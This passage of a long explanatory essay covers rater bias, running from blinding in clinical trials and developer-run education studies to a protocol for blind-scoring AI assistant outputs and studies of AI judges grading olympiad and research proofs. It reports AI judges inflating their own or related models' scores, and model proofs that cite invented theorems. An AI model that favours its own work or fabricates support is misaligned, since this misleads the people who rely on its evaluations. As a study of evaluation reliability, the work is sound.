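|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Two assessors, same patients | 21 | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Two assessors, same patients | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials | 397 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
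| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |

Pooled comparisons between trials show some exaggeration, but Pitre and colleagues have low certainty in that figure because most of the underlying studies had a high risk of bias. They have moderate certainty in the figure from comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial.

Comparisons between different trials are limited because the trials differ in more than blinding. Unblinded trials may, for example, include a broader mix of patients and supervise treatment less closely, which would shrink the measured effect and hide exaggeration by the assessors. Moustgaard and colleagues can't rule this out, though they expect most such differences to make blinding look more important than it is. Some blinded assessors may also have worked out which treatment each patient received.

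Trials with two assessors avoid most of these problems but have others. In all 21 trials, the assessors differed in more than whether they knew which treatment the patient had received. One might be a nurse and the other a doctor, or one might examine the wound while the other looked at a photograph. These differences did not clearly affect the results. The design is also rare, and researchers who add a blinded assessor may be the ones with reason to expect bias.

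Comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within one trial shows how much knowing the treatment changed the verdicts in that trial, while comparing many trials shows whether unblinded trials as a group report larger effects. Both results can be right if most unblinded assessors are fairly neutral and some are not. But a developer who scores her own system, or an author who rates outputs for their own AI paper, is unlikely to be neutral. Moustgaard and colleagues call their result surprising and still recommend blinding wherever it is feasible.

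### When developers evaluate their own teaching programmes

Education research offers a comparison closer to the developer's position. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) used evaluations from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government archive of research on teaching programmes. Among studies of the same programme, those that its developers had run or paid for showed effects 1.7 times as large as the independent ones.

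Comparing studies of the same programme rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that developers who commission studies have better programmes. Wolf and colleagues controlled for several features of the studies, but developers may still choose schools that suit the programme, or give teachers more help than they would normally get. Pupils would then really learn more, though other schools might not see the same gains.

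Selective reporting is another possibility, and Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely to withhold disappointing results. In The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, which covers a 2019 draft of the study, Wolf speculates that developers "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away". The article also describes studies that dropped struggling pupils from the treatment group but not the comparison group, and developers who wrote their own tests.

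The Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) summarises an analysis of 645 studies in which effects were about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones. It also summarises research that found much larger effects when tests covered material only the treated pupils had studied. The charity's developer has the same problem, because her prompt repeats two of her criteria.

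Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, analysed pupils' answers to individual questions to find out why effects are larger on researchers' own tests than on independent ones. Across 54 outcomes from 32 randomised trials, the gap was 0.14 standard deviations. This was partly because the programmes helped much more with some questions than with others, but allowing for that only reduced the gap to 0.12. Gilbert and Soland also cite a trial in which leaving out a single question cut the effect by 40%. A developer can check her rubric the same way, by recalculating the gain with each criterion left out in turn.

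Much of the gap in education could arise even if machines marked every test, so blinding the raters would not remove it.

### How to blind a comparison of AI outputs

To compare the old and new versions of her assistant blind, the charity's developer needs a colleague to keep the record of which version produced which output. She also needs at least three raters, as the Melbourne group advises, ideally people who have never seen the assistant's work.

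1. Before producing any answers, write down the rubric, the test proposals, the number of raters and the comparison to be made. Use proposals that played no part in writing the prompt.
2. Run both versions on every proposal with the same settings. Keep every answer, including the broken ones, and don't rerun a version because its answer disappoints.
3. Remove version numbers, model names, file names, dates and any sentence in which the assistant describes itself. Give all the answers the same layout. Apply one fixed rule to both versions so that nobody improves the wording of one of them.
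4. Have the colleague label each answer with a random code, mix the versions together and keep the key. Give each rater a different order, so that neither version gains from a rater's lenient afternoon. If the raters compare pairs, randomise which answer comes first.
5. Hide the hypothesis. Tell the raters that they are scoring advice on grant proposals, but not that one version is newer or that the developer has been working on alternatives and confidence.
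6. Have the raters score alone and hand in their scores before they discuss anything.
7. Only then reveal that there were two versions. Ask the raters to guess which one wrote each answer, and why they think so.
8. Open the key and make the comparison from step 1.

Double-blind refereeing of mathematical proofs rests on the same idea. Carefully removing clues can work. Hróbjartsson and colleagues blanked out the results in each trial's published report before rating the trial's design, and nobody saw the results by accident. But simply describing assessors as "blinded" doesn't give much assurance that they were. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* covers 18 studies that relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported blinding, but five did not explain how they maintained it.

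The guesses in step 7 show whether the blinding held. With ten proposals there are twenty answers, and a rater who guesses by coin flip gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A rater who gets 15 or more wrong has probably also told the versions apart but swapped the labels. The raters' reasons for their guesses matter because a rater may guess correctly just by assuming that the better answers come from the newer version, which doesn't mean that the blinding failed.

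A recognisable style, such as the new version's sentence about confidence, is harder to remove than a name. Models also differ in the length, phrasing and layout of their answers. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found the same problem in trials where X-rays showed ceramic material used only in the experimental treatment, and they excluded those trials. The developer can't delete the sentence about confidence, because it earns points under the rubric. She could have another model rewrite all the answers in one style, but that might improve weak arguments or make strong ones less clear.

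A better option is to add a third set of answers, made by attaching a stock alternative and a stock confidence sentence to the old ones. Like a placebo in a drug trial, this set keeps raters from identifying the new version by those sentences alone. If the padded old answers score as high as the new ones, the rubric is probably rewarding the sentences rather than better reasoning.

### What carries over from medicine

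The basic mechanism should carry over. In both settings a person with a preference makes a judgment that leaves room for interpretation. The design carries over too, and it is much cheaper with text than with patients. The developer already has her own unblinded scores, so she can ask a blinded panel to score the same answers and compare the gains:

excess gain = (new − old, her scores) − (new − old, panel's scores)

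Her own scores rose by 1.2 points. If the panel's average rose by 0.4, from 6.5 to 6.9, her gain would exceed the panel's by 0.8. Any constant difference in strictness between her and the panel cancels out in the subtraction. The excess may not be purely bias, because she may understand the proposals better than the panel does, and with only ten proposals some of it could be chance.

The size of the effect in these trials cannot be used to estimate bias in rubric scores. An odds ratio for unhealed wounds does not convert into points on a rubric, and no clinical trial measured how much developers favour their own prompts. The findings also come from human assessors, not AI judges. An AI judge may favour its own outputs too, but hope and expectation do not obviously explain this, and hiding the source may not prevent it if the judge responds to their style.

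A trial also normally keeps its treatment the same while the assessors work, but the developer changes her prompt after each round of scoring. A small bias in one round can therefore influence her next prompt. None of these clinical studies measured how such a bias builds up.

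## Olympiad proofs graded by mathematicians and by AI models

Judging a mathematical proof leaves less room for opinion than judging an intelligence report or a healing wound, because mathematicians who disagree about whether a step follows can usually settle it by working through the step. Experts can therefore show when an AI judge has scored a proof wrongly, and check whether the judge makes more errors on its own proofs than on other models' proofs.

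### Eleven models at the 2025 US olympiad

In the USA Mathematical Olympiad, the country's best high-school mathematicians get two days to write proofs for six problems. Each proof earns 0 to 7 points, for a maximum total of 42. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven language models attempt each of the 2025 problems four times.

The four graders had each been on their country's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection for a national team. Two graders marked each problem independently. The US olympiad doesn't publish a marking scheme, so the graders wrote their own, listing the steps that earn points. On the first problem, a proof got one point for a formula for each digit of a number, three for rearranging the formula, two for a bound and one for the finish. These criteria are much more specific than one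 like "considers an alternative", so graders have less to disagree about.

Graders received most of the proofs as anonymous PDFs, but the proofs from five models added after the first round of grading were not fully anonymous. Those five include the four highest-scoring models, so the graders' expectations could have raised those scores. On the first problem, however, the top four averaged between 4.0 and 7.0 points, while none of the six anonymous models averaged more than 1.5. Expectations alone are unlikely to produce a gap that large under such a specific grading scheme.

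Petrov and colleagues also had three models grade the proofs: OpenAI's o4-mini and o3-mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Each AI judge received the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded proof. The table gives average totals out of 42.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
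| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 19.3 | 14.9 | 6.4 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini Flash-Thinking | 1.8 | 10.5 | 14.1 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

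Human graders gave o3-mini 0.9 points, and it gave itself 19.5, nearly 22 times as many. Claude 3.7 got 1.5 from human graders and 18.4 from itself, and o4-mini got 8.0 and 15.9. Someone who relied on o3-mini's own grading would have wrongly concluded that it could do almost half of the olympiad.

### Leniency and self-preference

A judge that scores its own work too high may score everything too high. Self-preference is the extra credit a judge gives its own outputs, or those of related models, beyond this general leniency. To separate the two, one can subtract the human total from the judge's total for each model, then compare the difference for the judge's own proofs with the average difference for the other ten models' proofs.

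| Judge | Excess on its own proofs | Average excess on other models' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18.6 | 13.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 16.9 | 12.6 |
| o4-mini | 7.9 | 4.5 |

Most of the excess is leniency. Claude 3.7 gave five other models higher totals than it gave itself, and o3-mini gave its highest total to QwQ, another company's model. The remaining three to five points could be self-preference, but weak proofs also leave more room for inflation, and o3-mini and Claude 3.7 wrote some of the weakest. When the comparison is limited to other models that people gave 2.0 points or less, the extra inflation each of these two judges gave its own proofs falls to about 2.5 points.

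As a judge, o3-mini was more lenient with some models than with others, which distorted its ranking of them. It gave 18.4 to the model that people ranked first and 19.5 to the one they ranked last, so its scores were almost useless for telling good proofs from bad ones. Petrov and colleagues suspect that presentation influenced its scores. It gave its lowest totals to Flash-Thinking and Grok 3, which often offered several solutions at once or set them out chaotically.

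The third judge, o4-mini, gave scores much closer to the human graders' but was more generous to models from its own company. It gave the four OpenAI models an average of 8.5 points too many and the other seven 2.8 too many. To test whether chance could explain this gap, Petrov and colleagues took the difference between the AI score and the human score for each proof, then shuffled the labels "OpenAI" and "not OpenAI" 10,000 times and recalculated the gap between the two groups each time. They report that o4-mini gave OpenAI's proofs 41.3% more points, while Claude 3.7 gave them 8.1% more and o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer.

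It is unclear exactly what the 41.3% measures. The formula in the paper's appendix would make it the gap that chance alone exceeds one time in twenty, rather than the observed gap. The totals in the table imply an observed gap of about 60% of o4-mini's average score, so the published figure may be the part of the gap that chance doesn't explain. The totals are still enough to show the favouritism, because only three of the 330 ways to pick four of the eleven models produce a gap this large, and OpenAI's four models are one of those three sets.

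The cause could still be the style of the proofs rather than the judge favouring related models. Human graders found the proofs by o3-mini and o1-pro clear and well organised, although they gave them almost no points. o4-mini overrated these two models most, by 10.2 and 11.6 points, more than it overrated itself. A judge that rewards tidy presentation would overrate such proofs whoever wrote them. The prompt for the AI judges didn't name the model that wrote the proof, so blinding would not have helped with either cause.

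### A jury of three models in 2026

The 2025 scores are out of date. On the 2026 US olympiad, GPT-5.4 earned 95.2% of the points and its successor GPT-5.5 earned 98.2%. MathArena, an evaluation platform run by many of the same researchers, produced these results and has since dropped olympiads because models do too well on them. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Benchmarks* how they graded the proofs.

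Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem, and the researchers heavily revised most of the drafts. Some drafts were so rigid that they excluded minor variations on a valid approach. Even after the revisions, small wording problems often misled the AI judges and caused much of their disagreement with human graders. Gemini also rewrote every proof in a standard format, and the researchers checked that it had followed their instructions.

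GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each proof and could run code to check calculations. If the three scores were within two points of each other (the researchers intended one, but a bug made it two), the lowest counted, because the researchers had found that AI judges tend to be too generous. Otherwise, each judge read all three assessments and scored the proof again, and the lowest new score counted. Finally, the researchers reviewed every proof by hand.

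| Model that wrote the proofs | After human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

Gemini and Claude each inflated their own results by 11 or 12 percentage points, while GPT-5.4 was almost exactly right about all three models. But Gemini inflated Claude's result by 19 points. A judge can only inflate a score by awarding points that the proof didn't earn, so it is fairer to compare the share of lost points that each judge restored. Gemini restored 44% of the points lost by its own proofs and 36% of those lost by Claude's. Claude restored 22% of its own lost points and 23% of Gemini's. By this measure, Claude showed no self-preference and Gemini showed a little at most. Little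 can be learned about any of the judges from GPT-5.4's proofs, because they had lost so few points.

The human reviewers' tiny corrections to the jury's grades are only limited evidence that the jury was accurate, because the reviewers read the jury's explanations while they checked the proofs and so did not grade independently. On the two geometry problems, where many proofs ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every error that mattered. If all three judges missed an error there, the final grade did not reflect it. Models can miss the same error, since Kohli's nine judges often made the same mistakes.

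MathArena also submitted AI solutions to the official juries of two university-level competitions. The Putnam graders knew that the solutions came from AI but not which model wrote them. The Miklós Schweitzer graders did not know that AI was involved, so they were better blinded than the graders in either olympiad study.

An official grader's opinion of a proof carries less weight when it is given outside the official procedure. The post *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* describes AI company representatives bringing laptops to the IMO's closing party and asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. Coordinators normally decide marks using confidential marking schemes, input from team leaders and discussion with one another, and the post advises scepticism about claims that coordinators have verified an AI result.

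### Proofs with planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 problems instead of collecting proofs from models. Each error, such as a lemma applied without justification, was chosen to lower the grade by a certain number of points. Two experts independently graded the 48 proofs, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and grades within one point of each other 85% of the time.

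The study covers 20 AI models, and its main comparison uses weighted kappa to measure how closely 14 of them agreed with the experts' grades. All 14 scored below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without those aids, the best model reached only 0.53. Having a model grade each proof 16 times and taking the most common grade helped slightly. With this method and both aids, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.64 and graded about 0.6 points too low on average, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.45 and graded about 1.4 points too high.

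Ospanov and colleagues also developed a method in which the model writes an argument for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair the arguments are. This raised Gemini 3 Pro to 0.63 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.66. The difference between 0.66 and 0.76 could be partly chance, because the test used 48 proofs from six problems. Models have improved since Gemini 3 Pro, so the best current ones may be closer to the experts.

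### Why a cheap judge can match an expensive one

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, published August 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It used IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 proofs for 30 olympiad-style problems, each graded by an expert from 0 to 7. The judges received a reference solution for each problem but not its marking scheme. The main question was whether a judge and the expert agreed that a proof passed (a grade of at least 6).

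The traditional meaning of the grades explains the cut-off. According to *Against exploitable rubrics* (vEnhance, 2024), a 7 used to mean a solved problem, and a 6 meant a tiny slip that the contestant could repair. A 5 meant a small gap or mistake that was not central to the argument, and a 2 meant a lot of genuine progress. A pass therefore means the proof is essentially complete.

On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B, a model anyone can download, agreed with the experts 87.5% of the time and cost $0.32. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time and cost $32.45. GPT-OSS-120B's figure was the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%, so the two judges were about equally good. The experts failed 71.5% of the proofs, so a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with them that often. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.72 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.68 for Claude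 and 0 for a judge that failed every proof.

These kappas can't be compared directly with the experts' 0.76, because pass-or-fail grading treats disagreements differently from the 0 to 7 scale. If an expert gives a proof 5 points and the judge gives it 0, they agree that it fails, but on the 0 to 7 scale the quadratic penalty is 25. If the judge gives it 6 points instead, they disagree about whether it passes, but the penalty is only 1. A judge can therefore do well on pass or fail while being badly wrong about how much of a flawed proof is sound. The errors in the proofs also differ, since Ospanov and colleagues deliberately planted subtle ones.

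Grayzel found that the expensive judges did rank the proofs more like the experts. The rank correlation with the experts' grades was about 0.71 for Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro and between 0.62 and 0.68 for the cheap models. All the judges had to choose from 0, 1, 6 and 7, so none could give the grades from 2 to 5 that people often gave.

Using several cheap judges made a pass more trustworthy. Across all 1,000 proofs, when all three cheap models had to pass a proof, experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed. When two votes out of three were enough, experts had failed about one in four. Requiring unanimity also rejected more good proofs, so the better rule depends on which mistake is worse.

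### What the judge is given

Grayzel's judges could compare each proof with a correct one. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such help matters. It introduces ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. Five experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. When more than one expert graded a proof, their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Six AI judges then graded proofs from the set with different amounts of help. The table shows the average error, in points, for three of them.

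| What the judge received | o3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | 1.71 | 2.84 |
| With a reference solution | 1.33 | 1.40 | 2.74 |
| With a marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| With both | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helped the AI judges more than the reference solution did, and five of the six did best with the scheme alone. The experts had graded with the same schemes, so some of this gain probably comes from the judges following the same rules and not from understanding the proofs better. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the schemes, and the experts were told to use them as a guide and to credit valid alternatives. The experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. Where a scheme gave too much weight to a minor step, the experts and the AI judge could both have followed it and agreed on an inaccurate grade.

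All six judges did worst when given only the problem and the proof. The charity's developer would put an AI judge in much the same position, because a grant proposal has no reference solution. Before anyone sees the assistant's answers, she could ask a grant officer to write a marking scheme for each test proposal, listing the strengths and problems a good answer should find. This would give the judge something more specific to look for than her five general criteria.

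The scale also matters when someone uses a judge to choose between outputs. Ma and colleagues had judges pick the best of 16 proofs for each problem. Human experts gave an average of 2.48 points to the proofs picked by a simple pass-or-fail judge and 4.14 to those picked by the best 0 to 7 judge. Always choosing the proof that experts rated highest would have given 4.62. On a hard problem, a pass-or-fail judge may fail all 16 proofs, and then it can't rank a nearly correct proof above a worthless one. The 0 to 7 judge also had more help and combined several gradings, so the scale may not explain the whole difference. Picking one proof out of 16 also exploits a judge's mistakes much less than training a model to raise the judge's scores.

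### Proofs that a program can check

Researchers can also choose tasks that are easier to judge. In one of MathArena's tests, models try to prove a statement that a recent paper has shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the AI judge only has to recognise whether the model claims a proof, changes the statement, admits that it can't find a proof or points out that the statement is false. When Dekoninck and colleagues compared the judge with a person on 100 responses, the two agreed on 95, and three of the five disagreements were the person's mistakes. The charity's developer could similarly plant a serious flaw in an old proposal, such as a budget that doesn't add up, and count how often her assistant points it out.

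Machine-checked proof, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou also relied on, is the strictest form of external validation and needs no judge or rubric. In MathArena's version, models use a formal language called Lean to prove results from recent research papers. A program checks each proof and also ensures that the model hasn't changed the meaning of the statement it was supposed to prove. A developer who checks her own model's proof gets the same result as anyone else would.

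It is also a hard test. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% of the statements and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 35.8%. The same models scored 82.1% and 91.5%, respectively, on that month's research questions that asked only for a final answer, although the questions were different.

The program can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, so it will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. MathArena therefore has someone experienced in Lean compare each formal statement with the claim in the paper. That reviewer also keeps only statements whose proofs can reasonably be written in Lean, so the test covers a limited part of mathematics.

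The program also gives no partial credit, so a proof with one small gap fails just as a blank page does. A failed formal proof doesn't show that the same argument in ordinary language is wrong. A marking scheme can give credit for the sound part of an incomplete argument, which helps a developer tell whether her model is improving.

Lean also doesn't assess whether a proof is clear or its result is interesting. MathArena's human graders found GPT-5.4's olympiad proofs easier to follow than other models' proofs, a difference separate from correctness. Referees of new research also have to decide whether a result is original and important enough to publish.

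## Research proofs assessed first by an AI company, then by blinded referees

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI chose its own graders, while the olympiad's official coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs. Both models got 35 of the 42 points, a score repeated in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The equal totals don't show that OpenAI's graders were as strict as the coordinators, because each group marked a different set of proofs. Even a friendly grader has limited room to be generous at an olympiad, because every problem has a known solution, whereas in new research often only a few specialists can tell whether a step holds.

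### The February round

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They said that they knew the answers but had never shared the questions publicly, and that the answers would stay encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system until the end of 13 February. The organisers asked for proofs at the standard of the mathematical literature, with no mathematical ideas from people, but they didn't enforce this and didn't grade the solutions. Mathematicians discussed the solutions on a public message board instead.

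The organisers had already tested the problems on language models. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models produced a confident proof for every problem, but only two of the ten were correct.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems as soon as the deadline passed. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he and his colleagues thought six of them had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, OpenAI no longer thought this of its attempt at problem 2. It stood by its attempts at problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 and described several others as still under review.

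OpenAI also explained how it had produced the proofs. The model was still in training that week, so different versions of it worked on the problems. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After experts commented on some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also passed proofs between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. For some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

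The five remaining proofs may all be correct, but they don't show what the model could do alone. An expert who asks for more detail at a particular step tells the model where its proof is weak. The withdrawal of problem 2 shows that OpenAI's first assessment missed an error that outsiders caught within days. One withdrawal out of six is too little evidence to estimate how often such assessments miss errors.

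At Google DeepMind, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave the unaltered problems to two versions of Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini models, with no human help in solving them (*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*). Both versions offered proofs of the same six problems and no solution to the other four. The team emailed the proofs to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, with a first estimate of which were correct.

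For each problem, Feng and colleagues consulted at least two academic mathematicians, some of them partly affiliated with Google, and sought more opinions where the experts felt less confident. They describe no blinding. By majority opinion, Aletheia solved all six problems, but this counts the better of two attempts at each. One version of Aletheia produced four acceptable proofs and the other produced five. The team chose which attempt to count and acknowledges using its own expertise to do so.

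The experts were unanimous except on problem 8. Before the deadline, three outside specialists in symplectic geometry had all judged that proof correct. A mathematician inside the company then expressed doubts, and Feng and colleagues asked more people. Five of the seven experts accepted the proof. Nobody found an error, but most thought parts of two steps were vague. The experts disagreed about whether such a proof met the team's definition of "correct", which was publishable after minor revisions. If the team had stopped at the three specialists, the paper would have reported a unanimous verdict.

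Together, the two companies vouched for proofs of eight of the ten problems. Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, puts the total at "at least six" and reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check. It was also hard to tell how much of the work people had done.

Announcements of AI results in mathematics often have these weaknesses. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that only successes get announced, and that the number of attempts and the amount of human guidance are often unknown. In February, a team whose system had failed could keep quiet about it.

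### The June round, step by step

For the next round, the organisers set up a foundation and took over the running and grading. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

Mathematicians first contributed problems they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They also wrote a statement in advance about how new and difficult the solution was. One expert refereed each human solution. The contributors then tried the problems on several current models, under an agreement that the provider would retain no data. The organisers dropped two problems for which the models had found a quick solution using existing literature. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten problems.

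The organisers ran four systems on their own cloud account. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call publicly available models many times and have them check one another's work. ProofCouncil came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the other two harnesses came from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Princeton. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. The organisers published all the proofs, logs and code.

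A fault in the API connection to OpenAI's model left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6, so there were 39 proofs to grade. The organisers gave the proofs random animal names, and only the editors could see which system had written which proof. Thirty referees, experts in the problems' fields, met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them read each proof and graded it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected.

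Some referees weren't sure how to distinguish minor from major revisions. For a proof with a mathematical error or gap, the organisers told them to imagine that a mathematician who knew the field had fixed it. If the referee would trust the fix without anyone reviewing it, the revisions were minor. Otherwise they were major. A correct and comprehensible proof couldn't be rated below minor revisions, however poor its writing or citations. Referees already make this kind of decision for journals, so they didn't have to rely on an adjective alone. The raters of intelligence reports had no comparable rule for separating "fair" from "good".

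Finally, the editors read the referees' reports and gave each proof one verdict. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

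On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed. No system did better than major revisions on problems 8 and 10, and none made substantial progress on problem 4. The Princeton team reported that technical faults had corrupted its run, so its result probably understates what its system could do.

A pass did not always mean a complete or publishable solution. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds. ProofCouncil solved only part of it, but the referees passed the proof because that part was correct and new. On problem 2, three proofs passed although they borrowed heavily from a published paper, in places line by line, without proper credit. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately for this. The referees were following the rule that put correctness first, so the seven passes measure correctness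 much better than fitness to publish.

The referees also caught errors that a reader outside the field could easily miss. ChatGPT's proof of problem 4 relied on a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. That paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. On problem 5, ChatGPT misquoted a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, which hid the main difficulty.

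On problem 3, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness, which uses the same OpenAI model, both relied on two similar lemmas and cited sources that don't contain them. The UCLA harness made this error despite costing forty times as much as ChatGPT on that problem.

### How often the referees differed

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, list the referees' individual grades. There are 100 grades for the 39 proofs. On 30 proofs, all the referees chose the same grade. On the other nine, they chose neighbouring grades:

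| Referees split between | Proofs |
|---|---|
| Flawless and minor revisions | 6 |
| Minor and major revisions | 1 |
| Major revisions and rejection | 2 |

The official report describes two of the six splits in the top row as unanimous calls for minor revisions. The referees disagreed about whether a proof should pass in only one case, UCLA's answer to problem 7, where two asked for minor revisions and one for major revisions.

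Kappa can be calculated from these grades. Averaged over the proofs, two referees of the same proof gave the same grade 82% of the time, compared with 32% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.74. They agreed on whether a proof passed 98% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.97.

Few other raters in this field agree so well, but two features of the round made agreement easier. Many of the proofs were plainly inadequate, and 17 of the 30 unanimous grades were rejections. Several rejected proofs included statements that they were incomplete. The referees also worked at the same meeting and could ask each other mathematical questions. The organisers told them to make their own judgments, but the referees of one proof debated whether to reject it. The grades were therefore not fully independent, although kappa requires them to be.

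Referees who gave the same grade could also disagree about the mathematics. When referees asked for minor revisions, the organisers recorded whether they had flagged a mathematical error or gap, or only problems with citations. In eight of the 17 proofs that passed, at least one referee flagged an error or gap and at least one other did not. They may have disagreed about whether a small omission counted as a gap, or some may have missed it. With only one referee, the problems reported would often have depended on who that referee was, though the proof would still have passed.

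The editors added their own judgment to the referees' grades. On problem 7, the ChatGPT and Princeton proofs got the same three grades: one "flawless", one "minor" for citations and one "minor" for a mathematical correction. The editors rated ChatGPT's proof essentially flawless but asked for minor revisions to Princeton's. The difference may have been justified, since Princeton's proof used notation that most mathematicians would consider incorrect. On problem 8, two of three referees asked for major revisions to ProofCouncil's proof, and the editors rejected it.

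Neither decision changed which proofs passed. But the editors could see which system had written each proof, so the last step was not blinded. First Proof had also accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, although it did not use them to pay the editors. A rule fixed in advance, such as taking the middle grade, would remove the editors' discretion. Alternatively, someone else could withhold the systems' identities until the editors had finished.

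The teams can't easily overstate their results because First Proof publishes its verdicts. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the account by that harness's developers, claims success on the same six problems that the editors passed.

### The October round

First Proof changed the scoring again for its third round. According to its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about thirty referees graded correctness, exposition and attribution separately, without knowing which system had written a proof. A system that used others' work without credit could therefore score well for correctness and badly for attribution.

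Scores ran from −1 to 1. A wrong proof could get a negative score, while a system that submitted nothing got zero. A proof counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. First Proof (2026) published the results on 14 October. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and three other systems solved four, three and none. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

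Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems and solved three of the other five. Feng and colleagues had likewise designed Aletheia to return nothing when it found no convincing proof, because they believed that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers if they were more reliable. Negative scores reward this caution. With them, the test also measures self-assessment, because a system has to judge its own proof before deciding whether to submit it.

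The separate scores also helped identify each system's weaknesses. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil was the best system overall, but a third of its solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

### Why the difference between rounds does not measure bias

OpenAI stood by five proofs in February, and its public model received passing marks on five problems in June. Too much changed between the rounds for the matching counts to show that OpenAI had judged its own work accurately.

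| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
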